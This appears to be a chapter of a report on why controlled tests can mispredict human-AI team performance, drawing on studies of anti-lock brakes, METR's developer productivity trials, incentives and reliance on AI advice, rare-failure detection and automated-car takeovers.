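People can also change how they do the main task once they have help with it. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation, or risk compensation when people respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that drivers are willing to accept a certain level of risk, so they offset any added safety by driving less carefully.

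Anti-lock brakes, the best-known case, stop the wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the car can still steer and usually stops sooner on a wet road. In early tests, according to Issues in Science and Technology, drivers travelled at a set speed and then braked. From such results, one German engineer predicted that fitting all cars with anti-lock brakes would prevent 10 to 15 percent of serious accidents. But in a later test-track study where drivers could choose their own speed, those who had practised with anti-lock brakes on wet surfaces drove slightly faster and needed as much distance for an emergency stop as drivers with ordinary brakes.

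*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a study in Munich in which Aschenbrenner, Biehl and Wurm randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes. The drivers then worked as usual. The researchers collected accident records from 1981 to 1983 and studied how the drivers behaved in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways in which drivers might cancel out the brakes' benefit, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

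Experts have described the accident results differently. Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, reports that drivers with anti-lock brakes had rather more accidents than drivers without them, while Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, reports no overall difference in crash rates. Evans, who worked for General Motors, adds that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they prevented, so the brakes probably reduced harm overall. Even if Evans is right, the fixed-speed tests did not predict the number of crashes.

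Critics question whether adaptation was the reason. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looked for adaptation in ordinary traffic. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues measured the speeds of passing cars from bridges over Ohio highways and used their number plates to find out which had anti-lock brakes (*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, 2001). Cars with the brakes were slightly faster on average at every site, but the differences were not significant. In a second study, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues lent people instrumented cars for a month with anti-lock brakes and a month without, and found no significant difference in speed, acceleration, following distance or overtaking (*NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, 2002).

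After the first study, the researchers concluded that drivers were not adapting to the brakes in the real world. Non-significant differences don't justify so strong a conclusion, but the results do cast doubt on the test-track findings. Differences in preparation may explain the mismatch. In an experiment by Smiley and Rochford, the drivers who went significantly faster with anti-lock brakes were those who had been told about the benefits and had spent half an hour practising emergency stops. Ordinary drivers get much less preparation. In a national telephone survey that Mazzae and colleagues describe, 65 percent of drivers with anti-lock brakes had received no instruction before using them, and 18 percent of all respondents did not know whether their car had them.

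Other explanations don't involve drivers taking more risks. When NHTSA researchers suddenly moved a foam car into drivers' path on a dry test track, 69 percent of the drivers did not brake hard enough to activate anti-lock brakes or lock ordinary ones. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found more accidents among older people in cars with anti-lock brakes and suggested that something about the system kept many drivers from benefiting, even if they understood it. A car that stops quickly may also get hit from behind. Using crash records from five American states, Evans estimated that on wet roads anti-lock brakes made drivers 32 percent less likely to hit the car in front and 30 percent more likely to be struck in the rear, with standard errors of 8 and 14 percentage points.

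Adaptation is not inevitable either. When Britain was about to make seat belts compulsory, John Adams, a supporter of Wilde's theory, warned that belted drivers would feel safer and so endanger pedestrians and cyclists. According to Pfafferott, the official evaluation two years later found that this had not happened. Pfafferott writes that drivers need to notice a measure's effect, or at least know about it, to adapt to it, and that they are more likely to adapt if they get immediate feedback, feel safer or gain new freedom to drive fast.

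By these criteria, the hospital's doctors would resemble the Munich taxi drivers more than the motorists in Ohio. They would know they had the assistant, use it every day and see it catch mistakes. They might then read patients' notes more quickly, even when they did not consult the assistant. A trial that fixed how long they spent on each case could not detect this.

### Developers who would not work without AI

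The choices that make a forecast wrong can also disrupt the experiment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, discovered this in two trials with software developers. Fortune reports that the first trial involved 16 experienced developers. They chose tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them faster.

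In data from February to June 2025, developers' tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer (METR, 2026). The developers had more freedom than in most tests, because they chose the tasks and did not have to use AI when it was allowed. They still used a tool that slowed them down, perhaps because they believed it was helping.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers returned, 47 new ones joined, and together they submitted more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 percent, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

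METR does not trust these estimates, because by then many developers disliked working without AI. Some refused to join the trial. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who joined said they had held back some tasks in case METR made them do those tasks without AI. One developer reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another did not complete any of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the rules.

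Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 10 hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Over all ten tasks, AI reduces the total from 110 hours to 92, a saving of 16 percent. If the developer withholds the tenth task from a trial, the trial will find no saving. Randomisation does not correct this, because it applies only to the tasks the developer submits.

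METR therefore thinks its second trial probably underestimated the benefit. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports this. It estimated a 6 percent speedup over the whole sample, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. Developers had the most reason to withhold those tasks. Still, the analysis could include only submitted tasks, so it does not measure the gains on the withheld ones.

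Some of the other problems METR reports could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. Some also produced code of different quality with AI, or took on different kinds of work that AI was good at.

Because of that last habit, time saved can differ from value gained. Someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten hasn't saved nine hours if they would never have built it without AI. METR found a similar difference in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of the work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures are self-reported, and the developers in the first trial had misjudged even the direction of the effect.

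The two trials don't cleanly show how much AI tools improved during 2025, because the tools, pay, developers and submitted tasks all changed between them. Based on conversations with participants, METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but its second trial is only weak evidence of how much more.

### Tests that leave the choice open

Comparing results with and without AI can be misleading if people choose when to use it. In the example at the start of this section, doctors used the assistant only for hard cases. In the hospital's records, they would be right 70 percent of the time with AI and 90 percent without it. The AI would look harmful, although it had added 30 points to accuracy in every group of cases where doctors used it. Matching cases by difficulty would help, but only if the hospital could measure difficulty as well as the doctors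 judged it.

The Munich study offers a better model because it randomised the equipment and let drivers behave as they chose. The hospital could similarly give the assistant to randomly chosen doctors, let them use it or ignore it, and compare their accuracy over all their patients with that of doctors without it. If both groups saw similar patients, this would measure the 6-point gain that the hospital wants to forecast, including any effect of doctors becoming less careful.

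The hospital could also estimate how much each consultation helps. If access raises overall accuracy by 6 points and doctors consult the assistant in 20 percent of cases, the average gain per consultation is 30 points (6 ÷ 0.2). But this is correct only if access makes no difference in the other 80 percent of cases. If doctors with the assistant read all their notes more quickly, the estimate will combine the benefit of consulting it with the harm of reading less carefully.

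Evaluators who need results for particular tasks can ask people, before randomising, whether they would use AI for each one. They can then calculate separate effects for tasks where people would use AI and tasks where they would not. To discourage people from withholding tasks, evaluators could also give them a better chance of getting the option they prefer. A developer who strongly wants AI for a task could have an 80 percent chance of getting it instead of 50. The analysis would have to account for the unequal odds, and the trial would need about 56 percent more tasks for the same precision. At 90 percent, it would need nearly three times as many tasks as at 50 percent.

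METR is considering several other changes, each with a drawback. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people would accept the rules. It could randomise developers instead of tasks, which would give them less reason to withhold particular tasks but more reason to refuse to take part. It could assign everyone the same tasks, which would prevent developers from withholding any, but the experiment would no longer show which work people choose to do with AI.

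A simulator study can also let drivers choose whether and when to answer messages that arrive during a drive. These choices would predict behaviour on the road only if drivers had a reason to answer and a reason to wait for a quieter stretch. A simulator removes one reason to wait, because answering at a busy junction cannot injure anyone.

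## How stakes change behaviour

Most controlled tests remove other consequences besides the danger of injury. Stakes are what people stand to gain or lose from a decision, for themselves or for others. A test may lack several kinds:

- Danger to oneself. A driver who takes a bend too fast may die, but a doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis is usually safe.
- Harm to others. The doctor's mistake may injure a patient.
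- Money. A test can have more of this than the job does, because researchers often pay for each correct answer and hospitals mostly pay salaries.
- Blame. A colleague, an employer or a court may later ask why the doctor followed the AI, or why the doctor ignored it.
- Time pressure. Ten minutes spent checking one diagnosis are ten minutes that other patients have to wait.

Doctors on a busy ward would face more risk of harming patients, more blame and more time pressure than doctors in the hospital's trial. Concern for patients might make them check the AI's advice more carefully, while time pressure might make them accept it faster. The hospital therefore can't assume that a low-stakes trial errs in a particular direction.

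### Driving where nobody can get hurt

A common argument is that people take more risks in a simulator because nobody can get hurt. This is true only if fear of a crash restrains drivers on real roads, drivers in a simulator respond to the missing danger instead of driving as they always do, and nothing else about the simulator explains why they drive differently.

*Validation of a driving simulator for speed research on two-lane rural roads*, by Higuera de Frutos, Sáez Torner and Castro Malpica, describes several earlier studies in which people drove faster in a simulator than on real roads. Törnros found this in a tunnel. Bella compared speeds at 11 points on a rural road and found that they were 1 to 12 km/h higher in the simulator. In a study by Llopis and colleagues, average speeds were about the same below 90 km/h, but above that people drove faster in the simulator. Bassani and colleagues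 also found that the gap grew with speed, and attributed it to drivers perceiving less risk.

Fear could explain a gap that grows with speed, since faster crashes are worse. But drivers in a fixed simulator don't feel the car's motion, so they may also underestimate their speed and go too fast even if they are trying to be careful. None of these speed comparisons separates the two explanations.

Higuera de Frutos and colleagues ran their own comparison on six bends of a road near Madrid. They measured 939 speeds on the road with a laser, then had 34 volunteers drive a copy of it on a desktop simulator that ran a racing game. The table gives speeds in km/h, averaged over the six bends.

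| Drivers | Road | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Slow (15th percentile) | 77.8 | 72.9 |
| Middle (median) | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| Fast (85th percentile) | 105.3 | 113.3 |

The middle speeds in the simulator and on the road almost matched, but fast drivers were faster in the simulator and slow drivers were slower. If the lack of danger made everybody less careful, the slow drivers should have sped up too. Perhaps only some drivers hold back because of danger, and the cautious ones slowed down in the simulator because they found the controls unfamiliar.

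On the tightest bend, where speed is most dangerous, the fast drivers in the simulator were nearly 15 km/h faster than those on the road, the largest gap on any bend. (The paper's text says drivers were slower there in the simulator, but its figures show the opposite.) However, the gap was also 11 to 12 km/h on the two gentlest bends, so danger does not explain the pattern well. The researchers also compared different people, volunteers in the simulator and whoever was using the road, and a racing game may encourage some people to drive fast.

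The truck drivers in the Fréjus tunnel are better evidence against a uniform effect, because they drove more slowly in the simulator than in the real tunnel. If danger had been the only missing stake, they should have driven faster. But the simulator also gave them no reason to hurry. Removing danger may raise speeds while removing the need to hurry lowers them, so in a simulator that lacks both, the two effects could cancel out and speeds could match those on the road by accident.

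Researchers could compare drivers' heart rates in the simulator and on the road to check whether the danger feels less real in the simulator. A lower heart rate there would support this idea, but it would not show that drivers take more risks as a result.

Researchers might restore realistic trade-offs by rewarding drivers for arriving early or fining them for crashing. The reward is easy to arrange, but the fine is much less useful because crashes are rare. The large American naturalistic study recorded about one crash for every 23,000 miles. At that rate, someone driving 30 miles in a simulator would have about a 0.13 percent chance of crashing, so even a $100 fine would cost drivers an average of only 13 cents. Researchers could fine speeding or close following instead, but the results would then depend on the size of the fine.

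### The laboratory effect

Mammography allows a closer comparison, because the same radiologist can read the same images with and without a patient's health at stake. In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with a common set that none of the nine had read there. They then compared the radiologists' decisions about which women to recall for further tests with the original clinical decisions.

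On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035), and they differed less from one another (p < 0.01). Gur and colleagues concluded that laboratory studies may misrepresent both how well radiologists perform in the clinic and how much they vary.

One explanation is that radiologists take more care when a missed cancer could kill someone. But the two settings differed in other ways. The study set held far more cancers than ordinary screening does, which can change what radiologists expect to find. Soh and colleagues point out that the radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis only in the clinic. If so, some of the laboratory effect could come from that help. Radiologists in an earlier study caught more cancers in clinical work than in a test, and Soh and colleagues give a similar explanation, that extra images were available only in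 the clinic.

Soh and colleagues tried to keep the available information the same in both settings, apart from one test without earlier images, and found the opposite. They made 15 comparisons between a reader's clinical work and a test. Four showed a significant difference in overall accuracy, and in all four the reader was more accurate in the test. They suggest that the stakes attached to recall rates in the clinic might have contributed. Australian standards ask clinics to keep recalls below 10 percent at a woman's first screening and below 5 percent at later ones, which could discourage readers from recalling doubtful cases. But if readers had recalled more freely in the test, they should also have recalled more healthy women, and they did not.

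The choice of images is another possible explanation. The researchers tried to give each reader ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, but they could not find enough missed cancers for five of the sets. A good radiologist catches well over half of cancers in the long run, so a set in which half were missed reflects unusually bad luck. The reader would probably do better on a second attempt without being any more careful. When five other experts read one of these sets twice, they caught a median of 70 percent of the cancers each time. A set made up mainly of cancers its readers had caught would bias the comparison in the clinic's favour.

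So neither study isolates the effect of stakes. A clinic could isolate it by mixing old images into the ordinary work of radiologists who had agreed to this in advance but weren't told which images were old. It could then give the same radiologists similar images in an announced test, with the same tools and the same share of cancers.

### Why low stakes can favour accepting the AI's answer

In human-AI teams, stakes may matter most when a person decides whether to check the AI's answer. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple model of this decision. A person sees the AI's answer and either accepts it or works out their own. A correct answer earns a reward, a wrong one brings a penalty, and working out an answer takes effort.

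Accepting the AI's answer is worth the reward times the AI's chance of being right, minus the penalty times its chance of being wrong. Working alone is worth the same sum with the person's own chances, minus the effort. Comparing the two gives a rule. A rational person accepts the AI's answer if:

AI's accuracy ≥ own accuracy − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose someone would be right 80 percent of the time alone, and the AI is right 70 percent of the time. A correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the person would give up a penny to avoid the effort of working out the answer. Avoiding that effort is worth a sixth of the stake, so the person will accept a drop in accuracy of up to about 17 percentage points. They will therefore rely on any AI that is right at least about 63 percent of the time, including this one. If a correct answer earned £1, the cut-off would be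 79 percent and the person would do the work themselves.

A test with small rewards can therefore make people seem to trust the AI too much when they are only saving effort. On a hospital ward the stakes are higher, but time may also be scarcer. If a wrong diagnosis and a minute of the doctor's time both matter ten times as much as in the test, the cut-off stays the same. The model also assumes that people know how accurate they and the AI are, but few doctors know this for a particular kind of case.

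Blame can also change the rule. Holstein and colleagues give every wrong answer the same penalty, but a hospital might be harsher on a doctor who rejected correct advice than on one who followed wrong advice. The model can include this as an extra penalty for being wrong after working alone. If that extra penalty is half as large as the reward and the ordinary penalty combined, a doctor who is right 80 percent of the time should accept an AI that is up to ten points less accurate (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1), even when checking takes no effort. A hospital that mainly blamed doctors for trusting the AI would give them a reason to accept its advice less often. An anonymous test involves neither kind of blame, so it cannot show which is stronger.

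### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues tested whether a bonus for independent work would reduce reliance on the AI. They recruited 180 people online and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each person saw the AI's suggestion and a rough indication of its confidence, then either accepted the suggestion or moved to another screen to choose an answer. A third of the participants earned a flat rate for correct answers. Another third earned a lower rate plus a bonus for each image they classified correctly themselves. For the rest, the bonus was larger but applied only when the AI's confidence was low. The maximum pay was £1.80 in every group.

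| Result | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p, plus 3p for own work | 3p, plus 6p for own work on some images |
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed, on average | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Correct | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

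The bonuses greatly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer but barely changed how often they were right. Some people collected the bonus by choosing to solve an image themselves and then entering the AI's suggestion, as several said afterwards. Others must have reached the same answer on their own, so not all of the 45 percent were copying the AI.

The paper reports both small differences in accuracy as highly significant, which is hard to believe. Each is about a tenth of a standard deviation, which for groups of 60 would normally give a t statistic of about 0.5, well below the 2 or so needed for significance. The reported values are 5 and 6, so the researchers' weights seem to have made the data look far more precise than they are. The drop in reliance is more than a standard deviation and does not depend on the weights.

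The most encouraging result was on images that people usually classified better than the AI, where accuracy was 49.9 percent without a bonus and 57.3 percent with the targeted one. That difference is a quarter of a standard deviation, which groups of this size could also easily produce by chance. It is still the result to follow up, because the model predicts that extra effort should help on these images. The drawback is that people in the targeted group reported a higher mental workload and completed fewer images than those without a bonus.

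This experiment changed what the money rewarded but not the maximum amount, so it does not show the effect of larger stakes. A hospital should still be careful with acceptance rates from a trial, because if a few pence can cut acceptance from half to an eighth, the doctors' own incentives could easily make the rate on the wards very different.

### Pressure from money and from the clock

Haduong and Smith added pressure directly. Introzzi's doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, cites their 2024 work as evidence that high stakes might influence decisions made with AI. In their experiment, 302 online workers judged whether each of 24 hotel reviews was genuine or deceptive. They gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Everyone judged some reviews under ordinary conditions, some with a bonus they could lose, and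 some with a 30-second limit. Depending on their group, they saw no explanation of the advice, the words that had most influenced the AI, or a short explanation written by ChatGPT.

The researchers measured appropriate reliance by how often people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the advice was wrong.

The 2024 version of the paper reported that people used the advice more appropriately when more was at stake. A later version, with ChatGPT explanations produced in January 2025, gives a different picture:

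- With no explanation, pressure made little difference to how often people switched to correct advice, but they gave up more of their own correct answers.
- With the influential words displayed, the threat of losing money made people better at switching to correct advice and no worse at keeping correct answers. The time limit made them worse at both.
- With ChatGPT's explanations, both kinds of pressure made people significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer. The time limit also made them significantly less likely to switch to correct advice.

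The researchers therefore rejected their hypothesis that pressure would improve reliance. Pressure had little effect on accuracy. Final answers were right 55 percent of the time under ordinary conditions, 55 percent with money at risk and 52 percent with the time limit. But people who could lose the bonus put in more effort, spending 40 percent longer on their first answer and 10 percent longer on the advice.

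The difficulty of the task may explain why the extra effort had so little effect. Before seeing any advice, people were right between 51 and 54 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, and several admitted to guessing. Thinking longer cannot help much if nothing in a review shows whether it is genuine. Such low accuracy also makes the second measure of reliance hard to interpret, because someone who abandons a lucky guess has not necessarily shown poor judgement.

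The statistics raise further doubts. The main regression has a single coefficient for pressure, so it cannot separate the effect of money from that of the time limit. The paper also lists identical accuracy figures for all three kinds of explanation, while its text reports highly significant differences between them, so either the figures or the text must be wrong.

The harm from the time limit is more plausible, since one participant described simply going with the AI's decision on the timed reviews. But most participants had time to spare, and the researchers attribute the effect to anxiety. Doctors who work quickly every day might not react this way to a deadline.

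### Whether higher pay buys effort or accuracy

Introzzi designed two experiments to isolate how stakes affect the use of advice. Participants watched moving dots for half a second, judged which direction some of them were moving together, and stated how confident they were. They then learned whether the trial carried a large or small gain or loss. Next, they saw an artificial adviser's judgement and confidence, and gave a final answer. Because the stake appeared after the first answer, it could affect only what people did with the advice.

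Participants also knew how accurate the adviser was and learned the correct answer after each trial, so they had what they needed to use the advice well. One adviser matched the participant's ability and another was better. In one experiment the stakes varied unpredictably between large and small, and in the other they came in blocks. Higher stakes tended to make people slower without noticeably improving their final answers. Having a better adviser helped more than raising the stakes.

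Economists have found something similar in tasks without AI. Introzzi cites a 1999 review by Camerer and Hogarth to suggest that the benefit of pay may depend on how complex the task is. Across the review's 74 experiments, higher pay most often left average performance unchanged. It helped most often with judgements that improve with effort. Higher pay also usually made results less variable and people less inclined to take risks. Both effects are consistent with the wider spread of speeds in the Madrid simulator and of radiologists' results in the laboratory. A test with low stakes may therefore get the average roughly right but exaggerate the differences between people, although the wider spread in both studies has other explanations.

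The payments in most such experiments are small compared with the consequences of a real decision. In 2023, Enke and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,236 students in Nairobi that included payments worth roughly a month's income. The students worked on four kinds of problem that reliably lead people into errors, such as giving too little weight to how common something is. With the large payments, they took about 40 percent longer, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

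Other recent results on AI advice are more mixed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people in one study asked for AI advice less often when money was at stake. Access to the advice made their answers less accurate, with or without the money. In another study, which had a separate incentive for each question, stakes made people more willing to withhold an answer, whether or not they had the AI. Stakes improved accuracy only for people who could see the AI's advice, perhaps because the advice was a source of error that they could avoid by being more careful.

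A doctor on a ward who cannot tell from the notes what is wrong with a patient can withhold a diagnosis and order another test, look something up or call a specialist. Doctors are more likely to do this when the patient may be in danger. Most of the experiments with AI advice let people respond to higher stakes only by thinking harder, which cannot supply missing information, so these experiments probably underestimate how much stakes change behaviour at work. The trial will miss this effect too if it does not let doctors say that they need more information.

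### Which stakes a test can reproduce

Time pressure is the easiest stake to add. A hospital could give doctors in a trial as many cases per hour as they see on the wards, with the usual interruptions. It should copy the real pace, because an alarming countdown may cause anxiety that ordinary work does not.

Researchers can also pay people for good decisions or let them lose money the researchers gave them, but they could not ethically take a month's salary from a doctor who misses a diagnosis. Even affordable payments can make a test less realistic, since a salaried doctor earns nothing extra for being right about one patient. Small payments may still help keep online workers from clicking through the task, as long as they do not reward people for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI.

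Blame is harder to reproduce. Researchers could ask doctors to explain their decisions to a senior colleague, which would show whether doctors find it easier to defend following the AI or overruling it. But researchers normally promise participants that employers will not see their results, so doctors who believe them have little to fear. Without that promise, some doctors would refuse to take part, and those who agreed might be unusually confident.

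Researchers can only describe harm to others in a test, unless they deceive participants into believing that a patient is real. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants diagnosed an illness with an AI's help. One group read that the illness was mild and easily treated. The other read that it was life-threatening and needed invasive treatment, and the stakes of its bonus were also different. Because both the description and the bonus stakes changed, either could explain a difference between the groups. A frightening description may make people more careful, but they still know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

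No ethical test can put participants in serious danger to make them behave naturally. An on-road experiment keeps some of the real danger.

Researchers cannot create some stakes in a test, so they have to study work where those stakes already exist. The hospital could do this by randomising access to the assistant on its wards, as long as care with and without it met accepted standards. It would also need safeguards for patients, and these can weaken the stakes. In the two Nigerian clinics, for example, the on-site physicians made a health worker's mistake much less likely to hurt a patient.

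## Rare failures and long use

Randomising access on the wards would keep the real stakes, but it would reveal little about how doctors handle the AI's failures if those failures are rare. If the assistant gives dangerously wrong advice once in every thousand hours of use, a one-hour trial has about a 0.1 percent chance of including such a failure. The hospital would need to observe about 3,000 hours of use for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Evaluators therefore put failures into their tests on purpose, but a one-hour test with five failures has 5,000 times the failure rate of real use.

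A test participant who has seen the AI fail twice in 20 minutes will expect it to fail again. A doctor who used the assistant for 20 hours a week would see a failure about once a year. The test therefore doesn't show what doctors would do once they have stopped expecting failures, which is what the hospital needs to know.

Even a conscientious doctor has reason to check an AI's answers less often when mistakes are rare. Suppose checking an answer takes a minute and reveals any mistake in it. If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, as in the food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, the doctor finds an error for every four minutes of checking on average. If it is wrong half the time, as in Haduong and Smith's hotel-review experiment, finding an error takes two minutes. If it is wrong once in a thousand answers, finding an error takes almost 17 hours.

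### Why people miss rare things

People miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It worries them because targets can be much rarer in real searches than in laboratory tasks. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, whereas a standard laboratory search has a target in half of the images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as large a share of the targets when the share of bags containing one fell from 50 to 1 percent.

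*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and separated two possible causes of the effect. People might become worse at telling targets from other things (lower sensitivity), or they might demand more evidence before they report a target (a stricter criterion). Sensitivity did not change reliably, but the criterion became much stricter, with a standardised effect of 1.80 (researchers usually call 0.8 large).

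Suppose the evidence in images with and without a target follows two bell curves whose centres are 2.5 standard deviations apart. A person who sets the cut-off halfway between them will miss 11 percent of targets and give a false alarm on 11 percent of the other images. If the person adopts a stricter criterion by raising the cut-off 0.75 standard deviations, misses rise to 31 percent and false alarms fall to 2 percent. When targets are rare, this change reduces total errors. It is a mistake only if missing a target is much worse than a false alarm, as it is with cancer.

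Expertise does not seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect. Drivers are also more likely to miss road hazards when hazards are rare.

The average effect may be too high, because smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. The effect was also larger when people were told after every image whether they were right. Radiologists seldom get immediate feedback, so Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start to count doubtful cases as examples of the rare category.

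For a doctor who checks an AI's advice, the AI's mistakes are the rare targets. Judging an argument about a diagnosis differs from searching an image, so the effect could be much larger or smaller. Doctors who rarely find out whether the AI was right might also not realise how rare its mistakes are, and might stay more suspicious of it than people in a laboratory.

A test may not need to make failures as rare as they are in use. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the effect grew by about 0.05 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. If that trend stayed linear below 1 percent, going from one target in 50 cases to one in 1,000 would add only about 0.1 to the effect. The hospital could then reproduce most of the effect with two AI errors in 100 short cases. However, this is a guess, because few of the studies went below 1 percent.

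### Expected events and surprises

People also react more slowly to rare events. A driver may brake for an expected event, such as a signal they know is coming in an experiment. An unexpected event is ordinary but happens at an unpredictable moment, such as when the car in front brakes. A surprise is something the driver had no particular reason to anticipate, such as a ladder falling off a van.

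de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, point out that researchers have measured braking times since the 1920s. Literature reviews from 1960 or earlier already showed that drivers could release the accelerator in 0.25 seconds in a stationary test but took up to 1.65 seconds in more demanding and distracting conditions. At 100 km/h, a car travels 39 metres in the extra 1.4 seconds. Those conditions differed in more than what drivers expected, so surprise explains only part of the delay. In 2000, Green reviewed the effect of expectation together with those of age, urgency and mental load.

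### Taking over from an automated car

The closest driving counterpart of a human-AI team is a driver supervising an automated car. The car does most of the driving, and the person has to step in when it cannot handle a situation. With partial automation (level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. With conditional automation (level 3), the driver may do something else until the car signals the driver to take over.

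Takeover time is how long drivers need to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) measures it from the takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. An international standard defines it as the time from the request to the start of manual driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) notes that some researchers say manual driving starts when the driver's hands return to the wheel, while others say it starts when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. Two studies can therefore report different times for the same behaviour.

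Zhang and colleagues collected 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies. The times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and when the request included a sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a device or looking at something other than the road. Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles* (2018) modeled 753 simulator takeovers and likewise found that repetition strongly influenced performance. An experiment that averages several takeovers per person will therefore make drivers look readier than they are for their first. Even the first takeover may be faster than it would be on the road, because people in an experiment on automated driving can guess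 that something is going to happen.

Martens and Zhang (2020) warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a presentation of the meta-analysis, that individuals could take much longer than the averages suggest and that collisions come from the extremes.

De Winter and colleagues examined how these 129 studies were set up and found that 96 percent used a simulator. Drives lasted 51 minutes on average, including practice, and often contained several takeovers. In 93 percent of the reported takeover times, drivers were responding to a takeover request. But when Boggs and colleagues analysed 159,840 cases in which self-driving test cars returned to manual control, they found that people initiated about three-quarters of them. In crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, the system gave no takeover request because it failed to detect the hazard.

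Many experiments warn drivers seven seconds before a collision, which de Winter and colleagues consider implausible. At 120 km/h, the car would have to recognise the obstacle from 233 metres away, and a car that could do this reliably should also be able to brake by itself. De Winter and colleagues had run such experiments themselves, and they accept that drivers will sometimes have to take over. They object that researchers chose an emergency that is convenient to measure.

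Driving automation can fail without warning, and a hospital's AI assistant usually gives no warning when it recommends the wrong drug. Takeover experiments mostly measure how people respond once they know they have to take over, but the doctor has the harder task of noticing that something is wrong.

### A simulator and a Tesla

Few researchers have compared takeovers in a simulator with takeovers on the road. Eriksson (2017) did so in *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, using different people in each setting. Twelve people drove a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on English motorways, and Eriksson matched them with simulator drivers of similar age, sex and experience. Every 30 to 45 seconds, drivers received a spoken and visual prompt to hand control to the car or take it back. They could wait until they felt it was safe.

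| Median time (seconds) | Simulator | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Handing control to the car | 4.20 | 3.18 |
| Taking control back | 4.56 | 3.08 |
| Slowest case of taking control back | 25.75 | 15.41 |

Drivers took control back about 1.5 seconds faster on the road than in the simulator, so the simulator did not have absolute validity. Eriksson suggests that drivers felt more at risk on the road, but the controls and the drivers also differed. In the simulator, drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen, while in the Tesla they could brake, steer or push a stalk. The Tesla drivers had also done extra driver training and had used driver assistance systems before.

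In the thesis, Eriksson nevertheless claims strong evidence of relative validity, because the times in the two settings had a correlation of 0.97. But Eriksson put each set of times in ascending order before correlating them, which discards the information about who was fast and who was slow, and almost guarantees a high correlation. For example, if five people take 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11 seconds in a simulator, and their matched partners take 4, 10, 1, 3 and 2 seconds on the road, the correlation is −0.42. If both lists are sorted, it is exactly 1. The 0.97 therefore shows only that the two distributions had a similar shape, with most drivers responding quickly and a few taking very long.

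Comparing the two kinds of handover is a more direct check of relative validity. In the simulator, taking control back took 0.36 seconds longer than handing it over, but on the road it took 0.10 seconds less. Because the order reversed, these medians do not meet even the weak form of relative validity, although such small differences could easily be due to chance.

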